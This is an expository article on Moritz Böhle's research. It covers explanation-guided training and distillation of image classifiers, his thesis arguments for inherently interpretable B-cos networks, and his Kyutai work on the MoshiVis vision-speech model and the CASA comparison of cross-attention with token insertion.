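Drawing boxes is expensive, but the method needed few of them. With boxes for only 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% had almost no effect on networks trained with the Energy loss but made those trained with the L₁ loss markedly worse.

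Some networks also classified better after guidance, but there was generally a trade-off. When the test images resemble the training images, the background is useful evidence, and guidance trains the network to rely on it less.

Guidance should help most when the background is misleading. The Waterbirds-100 dataset creates this situation artificially by always showing landbirds on land and waterbirds on water in the training images, so a network can classify them from the background alone. In the test images, both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. Amin Parchami-Araghi, another researcher in the group, tested guidance on this dataset with boxes for 1% of the training images.

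The Energy loss raised the B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1% and its overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The L₁ loss raised them to 51.1% and 69.5%, respectively. Guidance also helped when the task was to classify the background and ignore the bird.

The accuracy figures are better evidence than an improved heatmap because they show that the network's behaviour changed. Guidance trains the heatmap directly, so it could improve the heatmap without making the network more reliable. But 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two answers, so the guided network still relied heavily on the background.

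### Teaching small networks with explanations

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student can match the teacher's accuracy and still use different evidence. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) therefore also trained the student to give an explanation similar to the teacher's for the class the teacher chose. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two explanations, using Grad-CAM for conventional networks and the matrix W(x) for B-cos networks. Parchami-Araghi ran all the experiments and shared the design and writing equally with Böhle and Rao.

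The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet of students with 18 layers, taught by networks with 34.

| Training images per class | Conventional, outputs only | Conventional, with explanations | B-cos, outputs only | B-cos, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 35.3% | 43.9% |
| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% |

Explanations helped most when data were scarce, which makes sense because each map gives the student information about an image that the scores leave out. The benefit almost disappeared with the full dataset. A competing method that matches much coarser maps did better with 50 images per class, bringing the B-cos student to 53.1%, but it reached only 63.9% with all the data.

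Students also inherited their teachers' focus on particular parts of an image. The group had used bounding boxes on VOC to guide one B-cos teacher, which placed 75.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes. A student trained to match only the teacher's outputs placed 60.1% there, and one trained to match its explanations too placed 71.1%. The second student also classified better, with an F1 score of 67.6% against 60.1% for the first.

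The results on Waterbirds were more modest. The teachers were networks that the group had guided to rely on the bird. On birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, conventional students of four designs got 20% to 28% right when trained to match only the teacher's outputs, and 32% to 38% when trained to match its explanations too. Guessing would give 50%, so the background still led these students to the wrong answer more often than not. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that longer training and more heavily altered training images made a student agree with its teacher more often.

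Recomputing the teacher's explanation for every altered copy of an image takes a lot of processing, so the team also tried computing it once and then cropping and flipping it together with the image. With 50 images per class and a different B-cos teacher, this gave an accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 33.4% for copying outputs that the team had also computed only once.

### Concepts, last layers and temperature

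Heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which concepts it finds there. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Sweta Mahajan and colleagues (2024) broke down CLIP's internal representation of an image into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named each feature after the closest match among 20,000 common English words and trained a simple classifier on the named features. Users can then see which concepts a classification depends on and remove the unwanted ones. On the Waterbirds dataset, keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Rao and Mahajan share first authorship.

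Two other papers concern easily overlooked details of training. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept pre-trained networks unchanged and trained only a new last layer. Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately, greatly improved the explanations. For one conventional network explained with LRP, the grid score rose from 52% to 92%.

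The likely reason is that ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the loss nor the predicted class, but it can change the heatmap completely. Gairola and colleagues built two last layers that always gave the same predictions, but their LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%. B-cos networks benefited from the new loss too, so the explanations of inherently interpretable networks also depend on how the last layer is trained.

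*Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) studies contrastive learning rather than explanations. Böhle writes in his acknowledgements that this work with Anna Kukleva began with a coffee break. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled images by placing two altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. A setting called the temperature determines which other images matter most. A low temperature separates individual images, which helps rare classes, while a high one favours broad groups, which suits common classes.

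Kukleva and Böhle proposed moving the temperature slowly up and down during training. In one test on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% without extra computation. They developed the idea and the analysis together, and Kukleva ran the experiments.

### The thesis and its argument

Böhle defended his thesis at Saarland University on 3 May 2024. Schiele, Zeynep Akata and Wieland Brendel reviewed it. Akata and Brendel had both published on explainable image classification.

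The introduction opens with a line from the European Union's proposed AI Act, which would require high-risk systems to "enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The distillation paper also cites the proposal, as a reason to expect that models will be required to be interpretable. On his personal web page, Böhle describes his focus as "interpretable, trustworthy, and responsible deep learning" but does not discuss AI risk or governance.

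The thesis acknowledges the appeal of post-hoc methods. A reliable one would let developers pursue accuracy without worrying about interpretability, and it would make existing networks transparent without rebuilding them. Post-hoc explanations have matched meaningful patterns in chemistry, pharmacology and tissue images, as well as in Böhle's own work on brain scans. If they were reliable, researchers might even use them to discover new signs of disease.

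Böhle mainly objects that post-hoc methods, by definition, don't account for how a network was trained. Under the heading "Details Matter", he points out that a single setting, such as the exponent B in B-cos networks or the temperature in contrastive learning, can change what a network learns and how readable its explanations are. A fixed method for simplifying any network may therefore work for one and fail for another. He concludes that designers should make interpretability a goal of the architecture and training from the start.

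This is a good reason to check post-hoc methods on each new kind of network, but it doesn't rule them out. *How to Probe* supports the objection, since the choice of loss changed the explanations so much. It also shows that retraining just the last layer, which takes little compute, was often enough to improve the maps from post-hoc methods. Böhle calls for research into when these methods can be trusted.

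A second argument is that unfaithful explanations give people confidence without reliable information. Böhle cites research in which people trusted a model more when it came with explanations, and would accept a less accurate model to get them, especially when the stakes were high. Across several studies he cites, explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour in some simple settings but not in more complex ones.

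Faithful explanations alone would not solve this, because people can misread them too. Böhle acknowledges in the thesis that he had not tested with human participants whether CoDA and B-cos explanations are useful, and he lists such tests as future work.

Böhle also disputes the common assumption that interpretability must reduce accuracy, citing B-cos networks that come close to conventional ones on ImageNet. In the final chapter, he first describes interpretability "without sacrificing classification accuracy" and later interpretability "at relatively minor costs in performance". The second version fits the measurements better, since most B-cos networks were slightly less accurate than their conventional counterparts and a few were clearly less accurate.

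Several open questions in the thesis's last chapter soon became papers. One was whether existing networks could be "B-cosified" as an alternative to training new ones from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. Böhle also reported early signs that the choice of loss affects explanations, which *How to Probe* later studied. He proposed putting an interpretable classifier on top of concepts extracted from a large conventional model, to better estimate how much each concept matters.

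Böhle also wanted to extend the approach to tasks such as detecting and outlining objects. He noticed that B-cos networks resemble a multi-layer version of radial basis function networks, an older design whose units respond most strongly to inputs near a stored example. Single-layer networks of that kind give low-confidence answers far from their training data and are harder to fool with deliberately altered images. He planned to investigate whether B-cos networks share these properties.

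## Vision, speech and language models at Kyutai after the doctorate

Böhle had moved from Saarbrücken to Kyutai by December 2024. His 2025 papers and his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, list Kyutai as his affiliation but don't give a start date or job title. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics website and his personal web page still describe him as a PhD student, but both are out of date.

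Kyutai started in Paris in 2023, according to Cyber Valley's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026). In its job advertisement *Technical Staff*, Kyutai describes itself as a non-profit lab for open research, focused on compact models that combine several kinds of input. It publishes its models as well as its papers.

Böhle has had two main projects at Kyutai. In *Vision-Speech Models* (2025), Amélie Royer and Böhle (joint first authors) and five colleagues introduced MoshiVis, a model that can talk about a picture. In *CASA* (2025), Böhle, Royer and Juliette Marrie (joint first authors) and two others compared ways of connecting images to a language model.

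Both papers are mainly about efficiency, not interpretability. Neither proposes a way to explain individual outputs or tests whether an explanation is faithful. The interpretability papers that appeared after Böhle's defence, *B-cosification* and *How to Probe*, came from his work in Saarbrücken.

### MoshiVis

Moshi, Kyutai's spoken-dialogue model, can listen and speak at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait for a turn. It could not process images, and adding this ability was difficult because few datasets pair images with speech, the model has to answer without a noticeable delay, and it should keep qualities such as tone of voice that a transcript doesn't contain.

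Royer, Böhle and their colleagues added small cross-attention modules to Moshi. A separate network, the image encoder, first turns the picture into a list of vectors. As Moshi produces its reply, the new modules compare its current internal state with these vectors and add information from the relevant ones to its computation.

A conversation that starts with a photograph may move on to something else, and image information could then interfere. Each module therefore has a gate, a number that multiplies the image information the module adds. The model recomputes the gate as the conversation proceeds. When the gate is zero, Moshi's own computation continues unchanged.

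Spoken data was scarce, so the team trained mostly on images with written text, which they call "speechless" samples. This can work because Moshi produces a written version of its speech alongside the sound, so it can learn what to say about an image without a recording. But written samples can't teach the model how to sound, which is one reason to include some speech. The team compared training mixtures with 0%, 1% and 25% spoken samples.

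Moshi generates sound in steps of 80 milliseconds, so each step has to take less time than that. The image modules added about 7 milliseconds per step, for a total of 51 to 59 milliseconds. Royer and colleagues used both spoken and written questions to test how well the model understood images. They also published sample conversations on the project page, where they describe the model as open source. The version of *Vision-Speech Models* that appeared at the CVPR conference in June 2026 is Böhle's most recent known publication.

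### Why video fills the memory

MoshiVis uses cross-attention, but most recent vision-language models don't. Their designers insert the image directly into the text. *CASA* examines what each approach costs.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, the model computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for every token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the result. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

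Suppose an image with tokens y₁…yₙ arrives after text token xₖ, and the model is now at text token xₜ. With token insertion, it computes

attention(xₜ | x₁…xₖ, y₁…yₙ, xₖ₊₁…xₜ)

where everything after the bar supplies keys and values. The image tokens sit in the stream like words, and they stay in the cache. With cross-attention, the model computes

attention(xₜ | x₁…xₜ) + attention(xₜ | y₁…yₙ)

The first term covers only text and the second only the image. Each new image replaces the previous one in the second term, and the text cache stays short.

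The difference grows quickly with video. In one of the paper's set-ups, the model receives two video frames per second, each taking 256 tokens, and writes about five text tokens per frame. After a minute, an insertion model has stored 30,720 image tokens and 600 text tokens. A cross-attention model has stored the same 600 text tokens but only the 256 image tokens of the latest frame. The insertion model also attends to everything it has stored each time it writes a new word, so it slows down as the video goes on.

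### Five differences between the designs

Böhle and colleagues split the contrast into five design choices, so that they could change most of them separately and measure the cost.

Cross-attention normally adds parameters because its layers have their own weights for computing queries, keys and values. Token insertion uses the same weights for images and text. A cross-attention model can also do this by reusing the weights of the text attention in the same block.

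Insertion also processes images and text in a single attention step, where they share a fixed total of attention and both have a position in the sequence. Ordinary cross-attention processes the image in a separate step and gives it no position relative to the words. The team built a variant in which the image step also includes the text written since the image appeared.

The extra step roughly doubles the number of attention layers. To avoid this, the team replaced every second text-attention layer with a cross-attention layer, which reduced performance only slightly.

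The model also updates inserted image tokens from layer to layer, whereas in cross-attention every layer starts from the same image tokens. In each block, inserted tokens attend to earlier tokens and pass through a feed-forward network, which transforms every token separately. This lets the model refine its representation of the image.

Finally, insertion keeps all past images available, while cross-attention as the team uses it gives direct access only to the latest.

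They measured speed and memory use on a single GPU with Helium1, Kyutai's two-billion-parameter text model. For streaming, they simulated live captioning and calculated how many frames per second the model could handle while writing five tokens for each frame.

| Design | Frames per second | Memory, streaming | Memory, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 6.8 | 6.1 | 32.9 |
| Cross-attention with shared weights | 7.7 | 5.7 | 32.0 |
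| Cross-attention including recent text | 5.6 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| Cross-attention replacing every second text layer | 7.6 | 5.7 | 29.0 |
| Cross-attention with feed-forward image updates | 6.6 | 6.1 | 57.8 |
| Token insertion | 1.2 | 29.5 | 62.8 |

Böhle and colleagues give no unit for memory in the paper or on the project page. Gigabytes would make sense, since two billion parameters take up about 4 GB at the usual precision.

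Cross-attention was five to six times as fast as insertion in this simulation and used about a fifth of the memory. At two frames per second, the rate used for live captioning, insertion would fall behind the video. No other change in the table affects streaming nearly as much, so most of the time and memory must go to keeping past images. Updating the image tokens adds to the computing load mainly in training, where it raises memory use from 32.9 to 57.8. In a smaller experiment, these updates improved scores on reading tasks by about two points.

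### A claim that changed between versions

The paper's two versions differ on how well ordinary cross-attention works. In the first, "CASA" named a new kind of layer, the variant that includes recent text in the image step. Böhle and colleagues reported that it far outperformed ordinary cross-attention trained the same way. On documents and charts, three versions of the design averaged 64% to 67%, while two cross-attention models averaged 30% and 32%. On general questions about images, the cross-attention models were slightly ahead.

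To find out why the text mattered, the team blocked individual connections in a trained model. When they prevented each token from attending to itself in the new layers, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 63.2% on questions about charts and from 75.1% to 37.7% on questions about diagrams. When they instead blocked attention to one randomly chosen earlier text token, accuracy was 76.2% on charts and 62.5% on diagrams. The team calls this second effect small, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of almost 13 points on diagrams.

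Böhle and colleagues proposed that a token's attention to itself works as a built-in gate. The more a token attends to itself, the less attention is left for the image, so the model can limit the image's influence without the separate gate that MoshiVis has. This experiment is the part of the two Kyutai projects closest to Böhle's earlier research, because it tests how a trained model works by intervening in it. But it concerns the design in general and doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

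In the revised version, the team reports that ordinary cross-attention comes within a few percent of insertion on most tests. If so, the built-in gate may still help, but it isn't necessary for a good model. CASA now stands for "Cross-Attention over Self-Attention", and the layer that includes recent text is one of several variants.

### What insertion still does better

The team tried cross-attention in two settings. They trained Helium1, which had previously handled only text, together with new image layers. They also adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with three billion parameters that uses insertion. They trained new cross-attention layers and the last part of its image encoder, but left its language model unchanged. The table shows the percentage scores on five of the nine tests.

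| Test | Helium1, insertion | Helium1, CASA | Qwen2.5-VL, insertion | Qwen2.5-VL, CASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (ChartQA) | 81.6 | 73.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 89.1 | 83.7 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 61.8 | 48.6 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 67.7 | 63.3 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| General questions (GQA) | 55.5 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 59.4 |

The gap is small for general questions and large for infographics, where the answer may depend on a small label in a crowded image. On the project page, Böhle and colleagues accept that some uses justify the extra resources insertion requires.

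The project page presents these scores as results for cross-attention, but the first version of the paper gives identical scores for the layers that include recent text, so they are weak evidence about ordinary cross-attention. According to that version, the Helium1 model with CASA also processed about three times as many tokens as the one with insertion, and at a higher image resolution, because insertion needed too much memory. With equal training, the gap might be wider.

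For Qwen2.5-VL, the difference in resolution instead favors the original model. When the team ran it at the same maximum resolution as their own model, its infographics score fell from 77.1% to 71.6%, reducing its lead from 17.5 points to 12.

Both CASA models did much better on documents and charts than mPLUG-Owl3, an earlier cross-attention model with eight billion parameters, which scored 55.9% on documents. But mPLUG-Owl3 did better than both on the general questions in GQA, scoring 65.0%.

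### Remembering earlier frames

A model with access only to the latest frame of a video can't check what happened earlier. The revised paper partly addresses this with gist tokens, one or more of which are placed in the text stream after every frame. These tokens have no meaning of their own, but they attend to the frame through cross-attention and remain in the text, where later words can attend to them. They thus keep a short summary of each frame after its image tokens are gone.

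Böhle and colleagues call the resulting performance on video questions "surprisingly strong". The first version of the paper reported an average loss of about 5.6 points on video tests compared with the original Qwen2.5-VL. This figure doesn't measure the effect of dropping past frames, because the team had trained the cross-attention layers used in this comparison with the whole video available at once.

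The design is best suited to live captioning. The team trained the adapted Qwen2.5-VL further on video frames paired with transcripts of the original commentary, and tested it on sports clips of about 20 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged its captions against reference captions, and it won 39.0% of the comparisons. Three models from the team that had created the training data, with more than twice as many parameters, won between 33.7% and 43.2%.

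The clips are too short to show whether captions stay coherent over a long video, where the memory savings matter most. The evidence for longer videos is about memory use. On a 40-second video, an insertion model that compressed each frame to 64 tokens needed an additional 1 GB of memory, while the CASA model's memory use hardly changed.

In a sample from the paper, the captions arrive 0.081 seconds after each frame, fast enough for live use. Their content is less impressive, as the model describes the Apollo 13 spacecraft "during its 40 years of space camp missions" and then discusses a camp director's career.
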